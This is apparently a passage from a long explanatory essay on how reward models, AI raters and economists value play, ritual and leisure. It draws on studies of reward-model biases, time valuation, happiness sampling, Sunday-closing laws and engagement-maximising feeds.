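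The difference was medium-sized and appeared even between reward models with identical preference data and training. The researchers also found it in the underlying language models, before any rater was involved, and it proved "surprisingly durable" when they trained their own reward models. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from tests of how chatbots balance honesty against kindness, for example when telling a friend that a cake is bad. The choice of original model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback data or training method.

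Many festivals are about family and friendship, so a chatbot trained with a Gemma-based reward model might recommend them more readily than one trained with a Llama-based model, even though both reward models learned from the same people's choices. At least one of the two would be in error, but the error could be either overvaluing or undervaluing festivals.

The evidence on religion is harder to interpret. Gemma-based models also ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did when the question was about the best thing, but they did the same when it was about the worst thing. They may score these words higher as answers to any serious question, without treating sanctity as better.

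### Whether AI raters can judge fun

If language models do the rating, it matters whether they can tell what people enjoy. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 121 board games, most of them newly invented variants of noughts and crosses. About 20 people rated how much fun each game would be on a scale from 0 to 100, without playing it. Language models from several companies answered the same question 20 times per game.

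Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings poorly. Those that reasoned in writing first did better, but unevenly, and more advanced models didn't consistently match people better. People disagreed about some games, with one group expecting fun and another boredom. Most models didn't reproduce this split, though GPT-5 did in one example. A rater that misses such a split loses the information that people disagreed, as a pooled score does.

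The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they evaluate games. Nearly all of it mentioned how challenging and strategically rich a game is. The share that mentioned the game's length ranged from 53 to 91 per cent across models, and the share that mentioned balance between the players ranged from 48 to 86 per cent. The companion study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, found that its own model of how people judge fun predicted people's ratings better than most language models did, though OpenAI's o1 was a partial exception.

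A rater that equates fun with strategy would probably underrate Bag on Your Head, but the experiment can't confirm this because all 121 games are strategy games on a grid. Collins and colleagues measured how closely the models' ratings follow people's and how far apart they are, but not whether they are too low. They also asked chatbots to rate games, whereas a reward model scores answers to people's questions. Their results give reason to doubt AI raters' judgement of fun, but don't show that these raters are biased against it.

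### What alignment researchers mean by value

Few researchers in the field seem to have asked what their ratings should measure. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that deal with human values more than in passing. Two of the five coders read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

A review of 94 papers found that 79 per cent neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences serve as a proxy for values in 82 per cent, and 87 per cent use some form of utility maximisation. Only 29 papers give the number of raters, which was usually under 100. In 91 per cent, the researchers don't say which group of people they want the system to agree with.

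Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Two coders agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but much of that agreement could be chance, because most papers got the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was only 0.22. It was 0.06 for the number of raters, which is surprising because that looks like a question of fact. The coders agreed more often on whether preferences stand in for values, at 86 per cent with a kappa of 0.47. The sample also ends in 2024 and favours highly cited papers.

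Smart and colleagues argue that treating preferences as values reduces complicated, culturally specific commitments to choices between two options, and they recommend drawing on anthropology instead. The lamp example supports part of their argument, since a choice between two plans shows which one a person prefers but not what the walk means to them. Utility maximisation is less clearly at fault, because a utility function can include the value of walking. When a definition is missing, a reader often can't tell whether a rater who marked down a pointless-looking ritual was making a mistake or doing the job correctly, though this doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

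### A direct test

None of these audits and experiments compares play or ritual with practical activities that are worth as much to the people who do them, so none directly tests whether reward models undervalue play and ritual. The EloEverything data would allow a rough first test. Its items include religious beliefs and practices, and a researcher could pick out all the games, festivals and rites and check whether the models rank them lower than other items that people rank equally high and mention equally often.

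A better test would measure the value of the activity in minutes of delay. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, but a researcher can vary the delay an activity causes until two answers tie. For the lamp, one answer would recommend the walk and the other the van, and the walk would get everyone home 5 minutes later, then 10, and so on. Suppose the townspeople would accept 40 extra minutes on average to keep the walk, but the scores tie at 15. The reward model then undervalues the walk by 25 minutes. The researcher would need to run the same test on ordinary comforts, such as stopping for a hot meal. If people would also accept 40 extra minutes for the meal and the scores again tie at 15, the reward model undervalues anything that takes time, not ritual in particular.

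The answers should be equally long, because reward models often favour longer ones, and the test should use reward models built on several different language models. Some versions of the question should say that the user has walked every year since childhood, to see whether this changes the score. Raters should also compare the same answers, to show where an error arises. If they too are evenly split at 15 minutes, the error comes from the raters, their instructions or the way their ratings were pooled. If they are evenly split at 40 minutes, the reward model has failed to learn their preferences.

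Comparing different activities could separate the remaining explanations. If pooling ratings is the cause, the reward model should undervalue a fast that few people keep about as much as advice on a grant that few people need, and it should not undervalue football. If harmlessness training is the cause, the model should undervalue a painful pilgrimage but not an evening of cards. The results would point to a bias against play and ritual themselves only if the model undervalued football, cards and the fast more than practical help that people value just as much.

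## How economists put a price on leisure

If we measure the value of a procession in minutes of delay, we still need to know what a minute is worth. Economists usually estimate this from wages, since someone who spends an hour playing cards could have spent it earning money.

### Why the last hour is worth the wage

The standard account is Becker's *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), which treats a household as a small factory that combines time with purchased goods to produce what its members want. Seeing a play, for example, takes actors, a theatre and the playgoer's evening, but economists had generally counted only the ticket price.

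Suppose one unit of an activity takes goods costing p and t hours, and a person does Z units of it. Someone who earns w an hour after tax, has other income V and has T hours to divide up faces two limits:

money: p₁Z₁ + p₂Z₂ + … = V + w × hours worked

time: t₁Z₁ + t₂Z₂ + … = T − hours worked

People can turn time into money by working longer, so the two limits combine into one:

(p₁ + wt₁)Z₁ + (p₂ + wt₂)Z₂ + … = V + wT

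The right-hand side is what the person would have if they worked every available hour, which Becker called full income. The price of each activity now includes the earnings it displaces. For someone who earns 20 dollars an hour, an evening of cards that takes three hours and 3 dollars of beer costs 63 dollars, though the household accounts show only 3.

A person who can choose their hours gains by working less if another hour of leisure is worth more to them than their after-tax hourly wage, and by working more if their last hour of leisure is worth less. They stop adjusting when the last hour of leisure is worth exactly that wage. Revealed preference therefore values that hour at the after-tax wage, not at zero, even if the person spends it playing patience.

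Researchers sometimes value people's time at zero. VoxDev, a website on development economics, reports that most of 106 studies of self-employed people in low-income countries either ignored the cost of their labour or set it to zero. On that basis, a farmer who gave up every festival to grow a little more maize would count as better off.

Becker's result also assumes that people weigh each hour against what it could earn. Some studies suggest that workers instead stop once they reach a target income. If so, their last hour of leisure needn't be worth the wage. For *Labor Supply under Temporary Wage Increases*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) gave randomly chosen sellers of a Swedish street paper a 25 per cent bonus on each copy. The sellers, who have a say over their own hours, worked longer and took fewer days off, whereas people with a target would have stopped sooner. When the researchers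 analysed their data as non-experimental studies do, the sellers seemed to have targets, so the earlier findings may be a product of the method.

### Pricing every hour like the last one

Suppose a woman earns 20 dollars an hour after tax, and her five daily hours of leisure are worth 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 dollars to her. A sixth hour would be worth less than 20, so she works instead. An analyst who prices all five hours at her wage gets 100 dollars, half of the 200 they are worth to her.

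Market prices also miss this kind of surplus on ordinary goods such as bread. The gap is therefore evidence of a bias against leisure only if the value of leisure falls more steeply from the first hour to the last than the value of other goods does from the first unit to the last. The value of bread may fall even more steeply, because the first loaf of the week could keep someone alive while the tenth goes stale.

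The wage is still the right price when the woman can choose which hour to give up. If a meeting takes an hour from her evening and she can rearrange the rest, she will give up the hour she values least and lose 20. But if the meeting clashes with the hour worth 60, such as a procession, she loses 60. The wage is therefore a poor guide to the cost of missing a festival or a match, which happens at a set time, and a better guide to the cost of missing a film she can watch tomorrow.

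Pricing leisure at the wage can also mislead when the wage changes. Suppose the woman's pay rises to 35 dollars an hour and each hour of leisure is worth as much to her as before. She keeps the hours worth 60, 50 and 40 dollars and works the other two. The total value of her leisure to her falls from 200 dollars to 150, but its price, calculated from her wage, rises from 100 dollars to 105.

The same thing happens between people. If a surgeon who earns 100 dollars an hour plays cards with a cleaner who earns 15, an analyst would price the hour at 100 dollars for the surgeon and 15 for the cleaner. These prices may correctly describe what each person gives up, but they don't measure who enjoys the game more. The same problem recurs when economists compare leisure across countries.

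### What people pay to save an hour

Economists can also estimate the value of time from choices between waiting and paying. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) analysed two experiments by Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times it showed customers in 13 cities and recorded, for each of 14.8 million occasions, whether the customer asked for a ride.

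A 1 per cent rise in price reduced requests for Lyft rides by 0.59 per cent, while a 1 per cent longer wait reduced them by 0.043 per cent. According to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money*, the average ride cost $13.83 and the average wait was 3.08 minutes. About 1.8 seconds of extra waiting therefore put people off as much as an extra cent on the fare, which values waiting time at between $19 and $20 an hour. The published estimate is $19.38.

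That is about 75 per cent of the mean after-tax wage and roughly equal to the median. When appraising projects, the US government has valued people's time at a third to a half of the wage, or $14.20 an hour at most, so it may build too few roads and railways that save time. Goldszmidt and colleagues also found that people valued time 50 per cent more at rush hour than off-peak, and minded each extra minute more when the wait was longer.

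Estimates from elsewhere are lower. *If time is money, here's one way consumers value it* (Dizikes, 2025) describes a study by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues of a Prague ride-hailing service on which drivers bid for passengers. The researchers estimated the average value of time at $13.21 an hour, and the top quarter of bids implied a value 3.5 times that of the bottom quarter. They warn that this figure isn't universal.

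In *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed*, Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2025) suggest valuing self-employed people's time at 60 per cent of the market wage as a rule of thumb. They offered farming households in Kenya trades between money, time and tickets in a lottery for an irrigation pump, and many of the farmers' choices were inconsistent. For example, suppose a farmer wants at least 4 dollars for two hours of casual work but would do the same work for a ticket. The ticket should then be worth at least 4 dollars to the farmer, yet the farmer will pay only 2 dollars for it. These distortions appeared when households exchanged cash for time or for goods, so cash prices may differ from what people's time is worth to them.

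The Lyft and Prague studies measure what people will pay to avoid waiting, which may be a poor guide to the value of other uses of time. Goldszmidt and colleagues apply their estimate more widely by assuming that all minutes are interchangeable. They note that nobody has run the experiment needed to test this, even for waiting and riding in the car. If a van replaced the lamp procession and got 200 people home an hour earlier, the Lyft figure of $19.38 an hour would imply a benefit of $3,876, even if those people had come for the walk.

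### Prayer, queues and work

In the simplest version of Becker's model, an hour costs a person their hourly wage, however they spend it. Becker used this idea to explain queues. If a government makes bread free but the supply stays the same, the queue grows until the time people spend waiting is worth as much as the bread used to cost. For people who earn 20 dollars an hour, that means a 15-minute wait for a loaf that used to cost 5 dollars.

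An hour in this queue has the same price as an hour of prayer because the price combines what an hour produces with what it is like to spend the hour that way. The same person may choose to do both. They queue only for the four loaves and would be delighted to get them without waiting, but if they value praying itself, they would lose something by skipping it.

The economist Thomas Juster used the term "process benefits" for the enjoyment people get from an activity apart from anything it yields. These are one form of process value, and Becker's model does not represent them separately. Heckman (2014), in *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker*, calls this a key limitation because parents in the model value having children but not the time they spend raising them. He also notes that if time has the same price in every use, the model combines everything people do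 outside work into a single good called leisure.

Becker did allow the price of time to vary. He thought time was often cheaper in the evenings and at weekends, when many firms are closed, and in activities that help people earn more later, which he said included a good deal of sleep and even some "play". This lowers the cost of play but still doesn't account for whether people enjoy it.

Work has process benefits too, and these break the link between the wage and the value of leisure. Someone who works an hour less loses the wage and also whatever enjoyment the work would have given them. They therefore stop adjusting their hours when

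value of the last hour of leisure = w + e

where e is the value in money of enjoying the last hour of work, and is negative if they dislike it. Suppose a musician and a debt collector both earn 20 dollars an hour. If the musician's last hour of work brings enjoyment worth 5, the last hour of leisure must be worth 25, or the musician would keep playing. If the debt collector's last hour of work is unpleasant enough to cancel out 5 dollars of pay, the last hour of leisure is worth only 15.

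Pricing both people's leisure at the wage of 20 undervalues the musician's and overvalues the debt collector's. Part of what the debt collector gains by going home is relief from the job, and pricing leisure at the wage wrongly counts that relief as part of leisure's value.

### How much people enjoy each activity

In 1975 researchers at the University of Michigan asked Americans how much they generally enjoyed each of 22 activities, on a scale from 0 to 10. Because general ratings may partly reflect what people think they ought to enjoy, such as time with their children, later studies asked about particular moments or episodes. Krueger (2007), who used several feelings instead of one enjoyment score, found that over four decades people came to spend less of their time on chores such as ironing and more on "neutral downtime" such as watching television. An analyst who prices both at the wage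 would count no gain when an hour moves from ironing to television.

Krekel and MacKerron (2023), in *Back to Edgeworth?*, used a phone app to ask 30,936 people in the UK, at random moments between 2010 and 2017, how happy they felt on a scale from 0 to 100, what they were doing and who was with them. The researchers collected 2.2 million responses and compared each person's happiness during an activity with that person's happiness at other times, adjusting for place, company and weather. They used the relationship between income and happiness to convert the differences into money. The last column of the table compares an hour of each activity with the average for the others.

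| Activity | Effect on happiness, in points | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, running, exercise | +6.7 | £11.74 |
| Theatre, dance, concert | +6.6 | £11.23 |
| Talking, socialising | +4.2 | £7.17 |
| Meditation, religious activities | +4.0 | £5.28 |
| Games and puzzles, not on a screen | +2.7 | £2.41 |
| Watching television or films | +2.3 | £2.38 |
| Gambling | +1.6 | −£0.09 |
| Sleeping, resting, relaxing | +0.9 | −£1.46 |
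| Working or studying | −1.6 | −£8.37 |
| Waiting, queueing | −3.6 | −£12.22 |

On this measure, an hour of prayer or meditation is worth £17.50 more than an hour of queueing, a gap larger than the UK's median hourly wage of £14.80. Some kinds of play are worth less, with games and puzzles valued about the same as television.

Company matters about as much as the activity. Being with friends adds 4.1 points and being with a partner 3.7. Because Krekel and MacKerron estimate these effects separately from those of activities, some of festival-goers' happiness would appear under "friends" and not under the festival. The activity figures alone would leave out that part of the festival's value. Company may also explain why people who chatted while waiting felt slightly better than during the average activity, a difference valued at £0.50 an hour.

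The ranking is more reliable than the amounts in pounds. Income is only weakly related to happiness in these data, and the researchers recorded each person's income only once, so they couldn't observe what happened when it changed. Without controls for factors such as health and age, the estimated effect of income is about 50% larger, which would cut every value in the last column by about a third.

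The negative value for resting is also doubtful. People reported about 1.7 activities at a time, and the comparison adds up the value of all of them. An hour spent only resting is therefore compared with, say, an hour of television and snacks. Measured per activity, resting is about average. Since the app records only momentary happiness, a ritual like the piercing ordeal in Mauritius would score badly.

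As a rough guide, these figures suggest that the last hour of leisure is probably worth less than the wage to the average person, because working or studying reduces happiness by an amount equivalent to £3.68 an hour. Krekel and MacKerron describe earlier theories as implying that leisure is worth more than the wage when people dislike their work, but the equation above implies the opposite. However, the £3.68 is for an average hour of work, and the last hour of a shift may be worse.

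Their estimates do agree fairly well with people's choices in one case. The estimated loss from waiting during a journey is £17.20 an hour, or about $21.50, which is close to the Lyft figure. Using the larger estimate of income's effect would reduce it to about £11.30.

### Hours that people can't choose

Many people can't adjust their hours as Becker's result requires. Suppose the woman with five hours of leisure takes a job, still at 20 dollars an hour, that leaves her only the three hours worth 60, 50 and 40 dollars. She would give up 20 dollars of pay for another hour off, worth 30 to her, but her employer won't allow it. Pricing her leisure at the wage now gives 60 dollars, when it is worth 150, so the error has grown from half the true value to 60 per cent.

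The error can also go the other way. If she loses her job and can't find another, she might have 16 waking hours free. Suppose three of the extra hours are worth 15, 10 and 5 to her and the other eight are worth nothing. Her leisure is then worth 230, but an analyst using her old wage would price it at 320 and might conclude that unemployment had greatly increased the value of her leisure.

Becker roughly estimated that commuters valued their time at about 40 per cent of their hourly earnings. He couldn't tell whether the figure was so low because his assumptions were wrong or because of sharp breaks in the supply of and demand for hours of work.

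### A day off that others share

Free time can also be worth more when other people are free. Eriksson and Ortega (2011), in *Incentive contracts and time use*, note that leisure is complementary in this way between spouses and other family members. If one family member takes an extra shift, the others may have a worse evening, but only the one who works is paid.

Suppose the law closes the shops on Sundays, so five friends who work in them all have the day off. Each friend values the day at 10 for every other friend who is free, which makes it worth 40 when all five are free. Then the law allows the shops to open, and they offer the friends different amounts for a Sunday shift. The table shows what happens if the friends decide one after another, each knowing who has already agreed to work.

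| Pay offered | Value of the day off at that point | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | Work |
| 35 | 30 | Work |
| 25 | 20 | Work |
| 15 | 10 | Work |
| 5 | 0 | Work |

The friends end up with 125 in pay instead of days off worth 200 in total. Only the friend who earns 45 is better off, by 5, and that friend's decision to work by itself reduced the value of the others' Sundays by 40.

An economist who looked only at the last friend's choice would infer that a Sunday off is worth less than 5 to that friend. This is true of a Sunday alone, but a shared Sunday was worth 40. Each friend chose sensibly given what the others were doing, but none of them could choose a day off for everyone. Five friends might preserve their shared Sunday by paying the first one 6 to stay at home, but a whole town would find such a deal much harder to arrange.

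Many American states used to have "blue laws", which banned most shops from opening on Sundays. In *The Church vs. the Mall*, Gruber and Hungerman (2006) compared churchgoing in ten states that repealed these laws between 1973 and 1998 with churchgoing in six whose laws didn't change in that period. After repeal, attendance among Catholics and Protestants fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 8, or about 5 per cent of the average. The share who attended every week fell by 15 per cent, but the share who never attended didn't rise, so regular churchgoers were probably going less often rather than stopping altogether.

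A general decline in religion or community life is an unlikely explanation. Gruber and Hungerman found no sign of a drop in attendance in the two years before repeal, and membership in non-church clubs didn't fall afterwards. Donations to churches fell, while other charitable giving stayed about the same.

Gruber and Hungerman model a single person who divides Sunday between church, work and other leisure. Repealing Sunday-closing laws gives this person more options without removing any. If they then go to church less, they must prefer what they do instead, so they can't be worse off. But the model leaves out the rest of the congregation. If a service is worth more when friends are there and the choir is full, some people may have stopped going because others had. Those who still went every week would also have lost something, but their unchanged attendance wouldn't show it.

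The attendance figures fit both accounts. A study of churchgoers who are too frail to work or shop on Sundays could distinguish the two, because these people's own options barely changed. If they went less often after many others had left their congregation, the loss of company would be a plausible reason.

The costs of a common day off are just as hard to infer from behaviour while the law is in force. Someone who keeps the Sabbath on Saturday may lose two days' trade each week, and someone with nobody to spend Sunday with might much prefer the 45 dollars. Because no shop is allowed to offer a Sunday shift, a researcher can't observe whether either of them would take one.

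Gruber and Hungerman also found that drinking and drug use rose after repeal, but only among people who were already religious. The gap in heavy drinking between religious and non-religious people shrank by about half. Churchgoers may have given up something that was doing them more good than they realised, or Sunday services may have helped some of them with self-control.

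## When observed choices overstate the value of leisure

If people who stop going to church then drink more than they want to, their choices overstate what drinking is worth to them. People can also spend more time on pastimes than they want to, and revealed preference then overstates the value of leisure. The clearest evidence comes from online services, because they record engagement in detail and use it to decide what to show people next.

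### Two selves and a bowl of chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping somebody will move it. If the bowl held salad instead, the host would probably be right to draw the same conclusion and refill it.

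Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may have trouble leaving. The researchers count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

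Suppose the items are videos. Each is worth v to the reflective self while it is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self wants one more with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". For someone who opens the app,

average number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

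average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos the user wanted to watch. The second covers later videos, which give the user no value but still subtract W each. If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten videos on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the service makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them better.

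| Moreishness (p) | Average videos watched | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A service that maximises viewing time sets moreishness to 10/11. The user then watches twice as many videos as they wanted and gets nothing out of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when moreishness is the only thing the service can change. If the service raises moreishness slightly further, the user quits, even though viewing time had been rising until then.

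Better videos can produce the same average. If q rises to 0.95 and p is 0, the user also watches 20 videos, but the net benefit is 20. An analyst who assumes that people watch only what they want would report a benefit of 20 in both cases, though none of it would be real in the first. This can happen even when the service aims to make its users happy, as it does in the model, because viewing time is the only evidence it has.

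Some moreishness can be good for people. In a detective series, for example, cliffhangers may be part of the fun, so v may also rise with p. If v = 2 + 0.4p, the net benefit peaks at 11 when p is 0.5. Maximising viewing time would still push p to about 0.93, where the net benefit is zero.

Engagement can also be misleading when nothing is moreish, if a service keeps people interested for longer while giving them less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. But they prove that if no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement leaves users nearly as well off as possible. A collection of crosswords might come close to meeting those conditions.

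A service can check which situation it is in by asking people how satisfied they were after a visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming. The service can also ask how long people meant to stay. Eliminating the time people stay beyond what they intended would be a poor goal, though, since someone who never opens the app has no such time.

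### Paying people to use their phones less

The user in the model correctly predicts what an average visit will be like, so users are on average no worse off than if they had stayed away. Real users predict less accurately. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that people underestimated their future use of social media and similar apps by about 6 minutes a day, even after being reminded of their recent use.

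The researchers asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. In a separate random draw, they gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. In most cases, people couldn't override these limits on the spot.

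The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. If someone gives up an hour of use for $2.50, that hour can't have been worth much more to them than whatever they did instead, though the free hour itself may have been worth more than $2.50. Use stayed 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The time people spend on an app therefore depends partly on how much they used it before.

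The limits are better evidence of a mistake, because nobody paid people to set them. Of those with the tool, 78 per cent set limits that constrained them and kept using them until the experiment ended. Their phone use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were already spending exactly as much time on their phones as they wanted.

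Allcott and colleagues then estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a drop of 31 per cent. If so, recorded use is about 45 per cent higher than it would be without those problems, and an analyst who treats every minute as wanted overstates the value of the apps. The estimate also implies that more than two-thirds of the use is not due to poor self-control.

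The result depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and the participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic. The surveys also guided them through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, so offering the tool alone would probably have had less effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's later policy paper, *Digital addiction* (2026), still relies on a field experiment that their policy brief dates to 2020. TikTok wasn't among the apps they focused on.

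### When staying away gets worse

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the value of time away from an app is fixed. But if all of someone's friends are on the app, an evening away from it may be lonelier than if the app didn't exist.

Suppose a student values a world without the app at 0, a world where everyone uses it, including her, at −3, and a world where everyone except her uses it at −10. She would have to be paid at least 7 to quit alone, so by the usual measure of consumer benefit the app is worth 7 to her. Yet she would pay up to 3 to make it disappear for everyone.

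Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether college students' choices overstate the value of social media, using experiments with real financial incentives. The standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, showed that the students benefited from TikTok and Instagram. When the researchers also counted the harm that platforms do to non-users, the benefit turned into a loss. They report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

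This error can occur even when people have full self-control. The student in the example always makes the best choice available to her, yet her choices don't show what she thinks of the app. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the same can happen with luxury brands, since owning none may lower a person's status.

For the five friends with a shared Sunday, by contrast, the last friend's choice understated what a shared day was worth. Whether choices overstate or understate the value of a communal pastime depends partly on how joining in affects everyone else.

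### Asking people what they want to see

Some recent studies compare the feeds that hold people's attention with the ones they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. By a measure of rank agreement, these feeds matched the engagement-maximising feed less closely than random feeds did. If engagement were just a noisy measure of what these people wanted, their feeds should have matched the engagement-maximising feed more closely than random ones did.

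People may arrange news in a study as they think a well-informed person should, just as they exaggerate how often they go to church. It helps to let them compare the resulting feeds. Participants in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted 48 per cent of the time, preferred a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time, and had no preference 23 per cent of the time. A feed based on preferences they stated through a structured manual method did little better than the baseline, at 33 per cent against 28. Stated preferences can therefore improve a feed, but much depends on the method used to collect them.

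*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) took posts from people's own Twitter feeds and ranked them by one of the values that mattered most to each person. The 141 participants saw this ranking beside Twitter's engagement ranking and had to say which contained more content reflecting that value. Their answers show whether they could see the difference, but someone who saw it might still enjoy the engagement feed more. All the posts came from a feed Twitter had already selected for engagement, so re-ranking couldn't bring back anything Twitter had left out.

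Engagement data have a larger gap of the same kind because they cover only what people do on the service. When someone closes a video app to play cards with friends, the app records only that the visit ended. If the app's algorithm then learns to prevent such endings, it will overvalue the app's videos and leave the card game out of its estimate of what the person values.

### Choosing comfort

People may choose things they don't much enjoy, even without an app designed to hold their attention. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler distinguish decision utility, which an analyst infers from choices, from experienced utility, which is how good the result feels. The two differ when people mispredict what they will like, as hungry shoppers do when they buy more food than they will want later.

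In the British phone survey, people were happier when exercising than when watching television. This doesn't show that they would gain by replacing an hour of television with an hour of exercise, since people tend to exercise when they have the energy, and a second hour of running is rarely as good as the first. Momentary enjoyment is also an odd standard for mountaineering or the piercing ordeal in Mauritius, since it would make choosing either look like a mistake.

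The economist Tibor Scitovsky offered a more specific account of the mismatch in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). *Towards an alternative paradigm of consumer behaviour* (Di Giovinazzo, 2010) explains that Scitovsky called it "unscientific" to treat preferences as revealed by consumer behaviour. He turned instead to psychologists' work on arousal, or how stimulated the brain is, which had found that people feel best at a moderate level. Someone who is cold or hungry gets comfort from reducing an unpleasant stimulus, but someone who is already comfortable soon gets bored and needs more stimulation. Scitovsky thought economists had noticed the need for comfort but not the need for stimulation.

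Stimulation usually takes skill to enjoy. A person who has never played chess sees very little in a grandmaster's game. Reason's 1977 review of Scitovsky's *The Joyless Economy* quotes his remark that "the consumption of novelty is skilled consumption" and reports his conclusion that Americans had bought too much comfort and too little pleasure. In *Our Disdain for Culture* (1992), a chapter of the book, Scitovsky blames education for part of this bias.

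Becchetti and Lubicz (2023) add an economic reason in *Scitovsky Was Right… and There is More*. Mass production has made comfort cheap, but learning to play the violin takes as long as it ever did, so demanding pleasures have become more expensive relative to comfort.

Suppose it takes ten evenings to learn to drum, each worth 2 less than an evening of television, and the 90 evenings after that are each worth 3 more. Over all 100 evenings, drumming is worth 250 more than television, but someone who decides one evening at a time will never start. An analyst who watches that person's choices will infer that television is better than drumming, which is true only of the first ten evenings. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that acting on a preference can change it, especially when it was weak to begin with, so a beginner's choices may be weak evidence of what the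 same person would want after some practice.

But many beginners never become good enough to enjoy drumming. If only one in 20 does, and the rest give up after ten evenings, the expected gain is 13.5 and the loss is 20. Staying with television is then the right choice, even though the few who learn to drum are delighted that they did.

Becchetti and Lubicz tested Scitovsky's idea with the European Social Survey. They used smoking, obesity and hours of television as signs of comfort-seeking, and education, volunteering, sport and religious attendance as signs of a taste for stimulation. People who watched more television were less satisfied with their lives, and those who played sport or attended services were more satisfied, even with income, employment, marital status and other differences held constant. In a separate analysis, the gain from religious attendance was concentrated among the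 most frequent attenders.

The results fit the theory but don't establish it. Obesity is not a leisure activity, and illness can keep people watching television and away from both sport and church. Becchetti and Lubicz use differences in fathers' education to try to separate cause from effect, but an educated father may also pass on money, contacts or confidence that make life more interesting in other ways.

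### Passive, demanding and communal pastimes

The evidence only partly supports the idea that observed choices overstate the value of passive pastimes that are easy to start and understate the value of demanding or communal ones. Allcott and colleagues note that Americans put smartphones and social media among the five activities they most feel they do too much or too little. Exercise is also on the list, which suggests that people have trouble doing some demanding things as much as they would like. But people exercise for their health as well as for fun, and nobody has shown the same for chess or choral singing.

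The key factor in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is how hard a pastime is to stop, not how passive it is. Video games can demand great skill and still be hard to stop, and the World Health Organization recognizes a gaming disorder. Watching a film is passive, but the film ends after about two hours. Some forms of gambling take little skill and others take a lot, and people can play too much of either.

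The communal part does not hold as a general rule, because social pastimes can be collective traps. The students' individual choices overstated the value of TikTok, for example. A choir is different if each singer's absence makes the evening worse for the others.

Choices about a single festival may understate the value of one part and overstate the value of another. A procession happens once a year and ends at the temple, so people are unlikely to overdo it, and each person who walks makes it better for the others. A family's decision to spend an evening in the procession could therefore understate what the evening is worth to the village. If the family also pays for a larger feast to keep up with its neighbours, its spending could overstate what the feast is worth.

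### Whether idleness is a mistake

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self is the one to trust, which is reasonable for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and regrets it. But a person who has learned that idleness is shameful may also feel bad about a harmless evening on the sofa and try to limit such evenings. In that case, the preference they state on reflection could be less reliable than the choice they made.

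Allcott and colleagues' results don't rule this out. The people they paid to use their phones less reported better concentration and less distraction, but no statistically significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. If the extra phone use had been a serious mistake, one might expect them to feel happier without it. But cutting an hour a day for three weeks may be too small a change to show up in life satisfaction.

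Scitovsky faced a similar objection. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *What Do Consumers Really Want?*, Jeffrey Friedman and Adam McCabe of the journal *Critical Review* saw "paternalistic implications" in a book that told people they watched too much television and prescribed music, painting and literature. Sen defended Scitovsky on the grounds that people hadn't chosen comfort after examining the alternatives. If they had, Sen thought, it would have been harder to press stimulation on them for their own good. By that standard, someone who can play the violin and still prefers television isn't making a mistake.

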